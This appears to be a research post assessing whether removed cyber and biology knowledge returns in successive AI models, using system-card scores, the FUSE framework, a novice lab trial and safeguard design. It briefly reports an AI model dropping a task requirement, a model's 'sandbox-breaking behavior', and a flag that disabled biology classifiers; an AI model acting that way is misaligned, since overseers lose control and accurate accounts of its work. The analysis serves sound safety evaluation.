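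General programming skill rose in the meantime. In one of Anthropic's tasks, a model has to write a compiler for an unfamiliar language. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 passed 65.8% of the harder checks, and later that Opus 4.7 passed 70.4%. In a task on speeding up the training of a small language model, the speedup rose from 34 times to about 51 times. A selective reduction in cyber skill would produce roughly this pattern, with programming improving while the cyber score stayed level.

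This pattern can also arise by accident. In the same release chart, Opus 4.7 scored 4.4 points lower than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. It also did worse at designing RNA sequences in a test that Anthropic runs with Dyno. Anthropic has not claimed to have reduced either skill. If abilities can decline without anyone trying to remove them, a level score on CyberGym is weak evidence that the reduction worked.

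Testing an otherwise identical version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction would show how much the reduction lowered the model's score. If that version scored 78%, the reduction would have lowered the score by about five points, whereas a score of 73% would mean it had no effect. Anthropic has not published such a comparison, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much the first model in the series lost.

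### The rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

The results below combine the figures Anthropic published for Opus 4.8 in May and for Opus 5 in July. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyber requests.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | – | 83.1% | – |
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
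| ExploitBench: complete exploits | – | 2 | 99 | – | 132 |
| Firefox 147: attempts ending in a complete exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any progress | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | – | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that have since been repaired. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets no hints about where the flaws are, so it has to find one before it can exploit it. CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, simulates operations with many dependent stages, and its scenarios are private.

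From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, scores rose on three of these tests. The CyberGym gain of 5.7 points is more than three standard errors, even if the two models' answers are treated as independent. The exception was OSS-Fuzz, where Anthropic considers the two models roughly equal, though Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 never reached it.

The released versions showed the opposite trend. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1% of the CyberGym flaws and Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0%. An outside tester with access only to the released models would have concluded that the skill had shrunk by a factor of seven, even though the underlying ability had risen. This is a real example of the refusal problem, except that a separate classifier did the blocking rather than the model itself.

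The next step, to Opus 5, was much larger. The best-known figure is the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench, which rose from 2 to 99. The 99 include repeated exploits of the same flaws, since the test has only 41. Anthropic ran five trials per flaw in each of two variants, one of which prompts the model to continue if it stops early. Out of about 410 attempts, the success rate therefore rose from roughly 0.5% to 24%.

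The average number of steps completed rose much less, from 5.56 to 10.14. Both figures can be right, because a complete exploit needs every step to work. If it takes k steps and each succeeds with probability p, then

success rate = p^k

With ten steps, raising p from 0.59 to 0.87 increases the success rate from 0.5% to 24%. This is only an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but it shows how a moderate improvement in reliability can produce about fifty times as many finished exploits. The average number of steps is therefore a better guide than the success rate to how much the underlying skill changed.

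Changes in the test explain little of the rise. Between May and July, Anthropic went from three trials per flaw to five. In July it also let each attempt run for up to 12 hours, compared with the benchmark's own setting of 5 hours. Anthropic retested Opus 4.8 and published the new score alongside Opus 5's, and the older model's average rose only from 5.45 to 5.56. Retesting the older model removes the most common objection to such comparisons, but few published ones do it.

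In the Firefox test, the model can look through all the available crashes and choose which to develop, so many of Opus 5's 131 successful attempts may rest on the same few flaws. If so, the 250 attempts carry less information than 250 independent ones. The Firefox and Chrome flaws are also public and already fixed, and Opus 5 has knowledge up to May 2026, so it may have read about some of them. The smaller rise of 9.3 points on the private CyScenarioBench is only weak evidence that contamination raised the public scores, because CyScenarioBench covers a different subject and Anthropic used just nine of its challenges. In ExploitGym, another test new to the July results, the model being tested also judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. The judge therefore changes with every version, which makes the versions' scores harder to compare.

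None of this seems large enough to explain the whole increase. By July, Opus 5 had overtaken Mythos Preview on two of the measures in the table but was still behind it in finished Firefox exploits. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, partly because of its cyber abilities. Opus 5, by contrast, was intended for general release, and Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cyber tasks.

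The UK AI Security Institute found an even smaller gap when it ran early snapshots of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings word for word. Opus 5 finished a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts, which the institute considered comparable to both Mythos models. No model finished a similar network with basic defences. Opus 5 got one step further than any other model had, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On an industrial network, which only Mythos Preview has finished, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5.

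In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. This is compatible with the institute's finding, because the institute builds its networks around outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, and getting through them may depend more on persistence than on writing new exploits. The apparent gap between two models can therefore depend heavily on the choice of test. The institute's results are the only ones in this series from outside Anthropic, and they cover Opus 4.8 only partially and don't include Opus 4.7.

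### Does general improvement explain it?

Anthropic says the cyber skill of Opus 5 likely comes from general gains, and several results fit this explanation. The model also improved at programming, computer use and long projects, and it is the first Opus model to score above the historical trend on the company's general capability index. Its cyber gains are also largest where general skill would be expected to help most. Opus 5 is nearly level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, which resembles careful code review, and furthest behind at turning them into exploits, which probably takes more specialised practice.

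A comparison with Mythos 5 gives only a very rough idea of how much the lack of targeted training may have reduced Opus 5's cyber capabilities. The two models have almost the same score on the general index, yet Opus 5 produced 75% as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 59% as many in Firefox and 31% as many in OSS-Fuzz. These gaps would show a considerable effect if the models differed only in cyber training, but they differ in many other ways, and Anthropic has not published what cyber training Mythos 5 had.

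The rise has at least two other possible explanations. One is that a model with strong cyber skills wrote some of the synthetic text in Opus 5's training data, and Opus 5 learned from it without anyone intending to train it on hacking. Anthropic's denial covers only deliberate training. No evidence shows that Opus 5 learned hacking this way, but the published description doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic may also have dropped the reduction. It described one for Opus 4.7 but doesn't mention one when discussing cyber skills in the Opus 4.8 card. For Opus 5, it claims only to have left out cyber training, which is a weaker measure than actively reducing the skill. If Anthropic stopped the reduction after April, part of the later rise in scores came from no longer suppressing the skill. If it repeated the reduction each time, the rise is evidence that general improvement can overwhelm it. The scores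 fit both explanations, which have very different implications for anyone relying on removal.

The series supports the limited claim that a model's cyber ability can rise steeply from one version to the next, even when the developer says it did no targeted training. It is much harder to use as evidence about removed knowledge, because Anthropic tried to reduce a skill, which a model can rebuild from general programming ability, and did not describe filtering any documents.

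Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5. It was the first Opus model to launch with cyber and biology safeguards similar in class to those of Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to Anthropic's more capable Fable line. The stronger safeguards are consistent with another rise in the model's abilities, but they do not measure one.

### The virology scores

In biology, Anthropic has used one test, the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly unchanged on several models. It reported scores of 0.50 for Opus 4.7, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.574 for Mythos Preview. In July, it added scores of 0.45 for Sonnet 5, 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.59 for Opus 5.

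The Opus models' scores therefore fell slightly and then clearly rose. If each model answered the test's roughly 300 questions once, the standard error of a difference between two models is three to four points. The 12-point rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 exceeds that error, but the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and the lead of Opus 5 over Mythos 5 are within it.

It is less clear why the score rose. Many of the questions include images, so better image reading could in principle explain the whole rise. Scores on the text-only questions would help test this, but Anthropic gives only the total.

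The two scores may also have been measured differently. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score. It states no such rule in the biology results for Opus 4.8, and by that card's general rule the score would come from the final snapshot with safeguards. If so, refusals by Opus 4.8 could explain some of the increase, but they are probably not the main explanation, because Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, which it could hardly have done if it had refused much. Picking the best of several snapshots might add a few points, but not all twelve.

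Results on other biology tests were less dramatic. On those two long tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87, one slightly higher than before and the other slightly lower. It beat Opus 4.8 at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble, but it beat Mythos 5 only when the models received a particular set of training data, part of which was misleading. Anthropic reports that both models noticed the problem and that Opus 5 corrected for it more consistently, so this advantage reflects better data analysis rather than more knowledge of viruses.

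One comparison in the series would have raised a false alarm. In a SecureBio test, models must design DNA fragments that gene-synthesis companies' screening systems would miss. The automated grader recorded no successes for Mythos Preview on ten targets and seven for Opus 4.8. With Mythos Preview as the reference model, a dangerous ability would have seemed to appear in Opus 4.8. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview, the stronger model, had chosen a reasonable approach and that the grading script wrongly penalised it. Opus 5 also succeeded on seven of the ten, and Anthropic doubts that differences in scores on this test mean much for real attempts.

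It is unknown whether any of these results concern removed knowledge. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's weakness in both cyber offence and biological threats partly to Anthropic's having avoided relevant training. Anthropic makes that claim only for cyber, and the explanation does not fit the virology scores well, since Opus 5 has the highest of the six models. Anthropic's system cards describe data filtering only in general terms. The one for Opus 4.6 lists "several data cleaning and filtering methods including deduplication and classification", and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 use nearly the same words. Chen and colleagues built a filter for weapons-related text at Anthropic in 2025, but these descriptions don't show whether the company used it, or anything like it, on the Opus models. A rise of 12 points might be a sign that such a filter had weakened if the company used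 one, but otherwise no knowledge had been removed that could return.

### Twelve models over 41 months

Jin and colleagues' framework, FUSE, covers more developers and a longer period. They tested 12 commercial models from four families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, released over 41 months. FUSE was designed to test a model's knowledge, its resistance to pressure, and how usable its answers are once that resistance fails, all in one procedure. Researchers usually test these separately, on different models.

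The knowledge test puts the four-option questions on biology and chemistry to each model directly and estimates its ability with item response theory. The defence test uses another AI system to play an attacker with general scientific literacy but no expertise, who adapts each message to the previous reply and pushes harder over several rounds. The harm test uses a separate set of open-ended requests, because a model with strong defences would otherwise leave too few harmful answers to score. An AI judge then scores how actionable the answers are.

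They do not add the three results together, because an ability estimate, a score for resistance and a score for severity have different units. The harm result is itself a pair, the share of requests that produce no harmful content and the severity of the rest. If the first is RR and the second H, and an unanswered request counts as zero, the average over all requests is

average harm = (1 − RR) × H

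Suppose an older model complies with 40% of requests and its answers score 50 for severity, while its successor complies with 10% and its answers score 60. Counting refusals as zero, the average severity across all requests falls from 20 to 6, although the successor's answers are more useful to an attacker. A developer that publishes only the average would report an improvement, even though the knowledge behind the answers could have grown considerably.

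Across the 12 models, knowledge rose within every family. Newer models were not reliably harder to persuade to give harmful answers, and models with similar knowledge could differ greatly in how well they resisted. The severity of the harmful answers stayed within a range of 8.6 points and did not fall. The three measures were only weakly to moderately related, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.56, so an improvement in a model's refusals gives little indication of how its knowledge has changed.

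Some of a model's apparent defence also comes from filters that some providers run in front of it, which drop requests without sending the user any reply. Jin and colleagues counted dropped requests separately from explicit refusals and found rates as high as 78.6%. Separating the two changed the ranking of the models by expected harm. A provider can switch such a filter on or off without changing the model, so two tests of the same model a month apart could give quite different results.

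The scores for defence and harm call for some caution. Three human experts agreed closely with one another, but the AI judge scored 23.8 points higher than they did on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm, on a 100-point scale. A constant error would not affect comparisons between versions, but the judge's ranking for harm correlated with the experts' at only 0.63. This makes differences within a band of 8.6 points hard to interpret, and it is safer to conclude that severity did not fall than to rank the models. Jin and colleagues use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

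The knowledge result is the most reliable of the three because the questions have fixed answers, so it does not depend on the judge, but it is weak evidence about removal. Most of the questions cover ordinary science, so a model family's score could rise without its newer models learning more about specific hazards. The researchers tested models through their commercial interfaces, as an attacker without special access would, and describe the result as the knowledge a model discloses. They could not train an otherwise identical, unfiltered version of GPT or Claude for comparison, and they did not set out to establish which developers filter their data. Scores would rise in a family whose filter had failed, in one that never had a filter, and, if general improvement were strong enough, in one whose filter still worked. The 12 models span four families, an average of three per family, which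 is enough to see a direction but not to find the release at which something changed.

Jin and colleagues also tested cyber skills on three models and found the same separation between knowledge and defence. They present these tests as a trial of whether the framework carries over to another subject. The tests don't cover long autonomous tasks, where Opus 5 improved a lot.

### Following one filter into the next model

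In the missing experiment, a developer would filter one model's training data, compare that model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, then apply the same filter to the next model's data and measure again. EleutherAI and Chen and colleagues each did the first half, measuring what a filter achieved on one corpus, but did not apply it to newer text. Maiwald and colleagues used the same filters to train models of five sizes, which imitates the growth from one generation to the next, but they kept the data the same. Their results bear on whether filtering becomes less effective as models get larger, but not on whether the filters miss hazardous material in newer documents.

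OpenAI came closest to the second half of this test when it reused its GPT-4o filter on the data for gpt-oss. But the comparison with o4-mini that Wallace and colleagues then published does not isolate the filter's effect. Comparing GPT-4o at the time with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter would have provided a baseline for the later result.

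## Does a low score mean that a model cannot help someone cause harm?

Suppose a developer ran that experiment and the new model scored as low on the removed domain as it should if the filter worked. If the testers had asked enough questions and ruled out refusals and hidden knowledge as explanations for the score, they could say that the model lacks most of the knowledge the test covers. To say that it could not help anyone cause harm, they would also have to assume that the model's test answers predict how much practical help it can give, that the test covered the topics that matter, and that people will use the model in the same set-up as the testers did.

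### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the first assumption directly. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on tests such as the VCT.

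The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Models that outscored experts on written tests therefore did not noticeably increase the share of novices who finished.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. When participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. But heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap, because participants who used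 the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

The result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

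The models also seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task unaided, about 28% would complete it with a model, though the plausible range is 15% to 52%.

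A high score on the VCT therefore does not show that a novice could use the model's knowledge, so a rise in that score from one model to the next may change little in practice. But one inconclusive trial of models from mid-2025 cannot show that the models of 2026 are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with models connected to further tools. They mention that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, the task on which their participants got stuck. On the other hand, real misuse would be harder than the trial, because the participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials.

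The result for growing cells is the awkward one for a developer that filters its data, because growing cells is a routine skill in harmless biology and a filter aimed at weapons would presumably not remove it. A successor could score at chance on the removed domain and still help someone with the ordinary science around it. This is an inference, since the trial did not include a filtered model.

Experts, as well as novices, might misuse a model. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. Trained scientists can recognise a wrong answer and may need help with only one step.

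An exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, suggests that such people get more out of a model. Five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But Anthropic describes no team that worked without it, so the benefit is the participants' opinion, not a measured effect.

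### Topics the test left out

Removal can hold in one topic and fail in another, as it did across viral families in the protein experiments. Suppose a removed domain has 20 topics, removal has failed in two of them, and the test covers ten chosen at random. The chance that the test misses both failures is

(10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 24%

With 15 topics covered, it falls to about 5%. In practice, test writers do not choose topics at random. Li and colleagues kept their most sensitive questions out of the public version of WMDP, so a public test is most likely to have gaps where a failure would matter most.

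Tests can omit whole fields. All five of the automated weapons-related tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 5 concern biology. The company did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons for that model and relied on monitoring and on classifiers that block the most serious chemical content. These safeguards may well be adequate, but they don't measure what the model knows about chemistry. If a filter had worked for biology and failed for chemistry, none of the five tests would have detected the failure. Most of the FUSE questions on specific hazards, by contrast, concern chemistry.

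A test can also cover a topic without measuring it well. On SecureBio's test of designing DNA fragments, Opus 5 had succeeded for 7 of 10 targets, but in September Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only 1 of 10. Anthropic distrusts the scoring, so it does not treat this as a loss of ability. It intends to drop the test. If a developer had tried to remove this skill between the two models, the low score would have made the removal look successful.

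### The same weights with tools and documents

A filtered model can answer questions about hazardous papers once it has the abstracts, so a score obtained without documents describes only part of what a user can get from it. Anthropic's RNA test with Dyno gives an idea of how large the difference can be, using a harmless task. In the basic version, a model has two hours and one million tokens. In another version, it has 24 hours, two million tokens, and eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, with their scores. Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did better in the second version on every measure except the prediction of all sequences, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. The extra time may account for some of the gain, but a developer that published only the basic version's results would understate what the same model can do for someone who has reports of earlier work.

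The set-up differs even between tests of the same model. Anthropic's virus-shell test with Dyno gives the model no internet access, while the experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 generally had web search and research tools. Both choices are valid, but each result applies only to the set-up used.

Search also changes what testers should compare. If a person could have found a document alone, the model deserves no blame for finding it. The quantity that matters is

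added help = success with model and tools − success with tools alone

Hong and colleagues measured how much a model adds to internet access by giving both groups the internet and only one group the model. A multiple-choice test without tools doesn't measure performance with search, either with or without a model. The more informative experiment for a filtered successor would give it and its predecessor the same search engine and compare both with search alone.

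The model that answers a user may not be the one the user selected. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable's classifiers block a biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 5 instead. A low biology score for Fable would therefore not cover all the answers its users receive, and the assessment of Opus 5 matters even for people who never chose to use it.

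### How Anthropic ranked two models with similar scores

That assessment rests largely on judgement. A model reaches Anthropic's upper weapons threshold, called CB-2, if it could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests. It had a small lead on the VCT, but after Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was the less capable model for this purpose and stayed below the threshold.

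Its most concrete evidence is the 24-hour protein-design project, which Mythos 5 completed in its only run and an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed in two runs with different effort settings. One Opus 5 run dropped the requirement that the designs avoid a closely related protein, then produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced nothing and went silent for its last eight hours.

Three runs are very little data. If the two models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one run succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. The comparison also used an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic reports whether the models delivered designs but not whether the designs worked in a laboratory.

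A larger project shows how much a model's results can depend on the choice of protein. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026), Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Laboratory tests confirmed between 22% and 35% of the individual designs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that Opus 4.8 succeeded on one target, a protein involved in inflammation, where the stronger Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic did not know why. A test on that target alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

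Anthropic has other reasons for its ranking. It saw Opus 5 get lost in checking its own work several times, and the model did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures of the RNA test when both had the earlier reports. Together, these reasons make the ranking plausible, but they concern working habits more than knowledge. A user who divides the project into short tasks might avoid much of the problem. Because of the ranking, Anthropic gave Opus 5 narrower biological safeguards than Mythos 5.

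### What outsiders can check

Anthropic did use human experts to test Mythos 5.1, and described its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for models of this class. The experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could provide). The median rating in biology was 2. Of three chemistry experts, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Reviewers also found order-of-magnitude errors, overconfident plans and few new ideas. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version that the experts used, and this suspicion modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

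An independent review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably stays below CB-2, but objected to how much depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also questioned the basic RNA test, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The 24-hour version partly addresses this, although it has no human results for comparison. The third objection, which is harder to address, was that Anthropic published no outside verdict on chemical and biological risk comparable to METR's test of the model's ability to do AI research.

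Outsiders can agree with a developer's conclusions while having little evidence about the model in question. One AI safety researcher accepted Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.5 but said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. He relied partly on the assumption that the model was broadly continuous with earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable for general ability, which tends to rise without large jumps, but poor for removed knowledge, because a filter that fails on new text could cause a jump in one narrow subject while everything else improves at the usual rate.

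Giving outside reviewers unpublished material can change their verdict, and they may reject an argument rather than just ask for more detail. METR (2026), for example, received such material when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Its original review, which did not concern biology, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

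Developers also need to fix a standard for human exercises beforehand. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that specialists would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the model stays below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Without a fixed standard, modest gains could add up in these exercises, as they can between small updates.

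### Why developers add several safeguards

Anthropic defends using judgement rather than relying on a fixed score by arguing that short tests may miss what matters most, such as whether a model makes biological research more productive in general. Even experts find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model. A fixed score could therefore be precise and still measure the wrong thing. The company also argues that once it has put the protections for a threshold in place, whether the model has crossed that threshold matters less.

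Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Because the model did better on tests, Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons, so it added stronger protections as a precaution. It did something similar a year later with Mythos 5. Anthropic placed that model below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought the model could still significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

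*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that outsiders cannot easily follow a decision to strengthen protections while declaring that a threshold has not been crossed. It proposes a series of intermediate warning levels. For removed knowledge, these would be useful if one of them were based on the predecessor's score, because the knowledge's return could then prompt a response long before the model approached CB-2.

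The layers of protection include classifiers that block incoming requests, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. *Claude Mythos 5.2* also reports that only vetted organisations currently have access to that model, through Anthropic's verification programmes. Layers work best when they fail independently. If a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and a later review misses 20% of those, only 1% escape both.

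But one setting can disable both. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant for internal use, that stopped the biology classifiers from blocking contractors' conversations and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers had flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

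Removal would still have worked with the classifiers off, except against a contractor who pasted in the missing documents.
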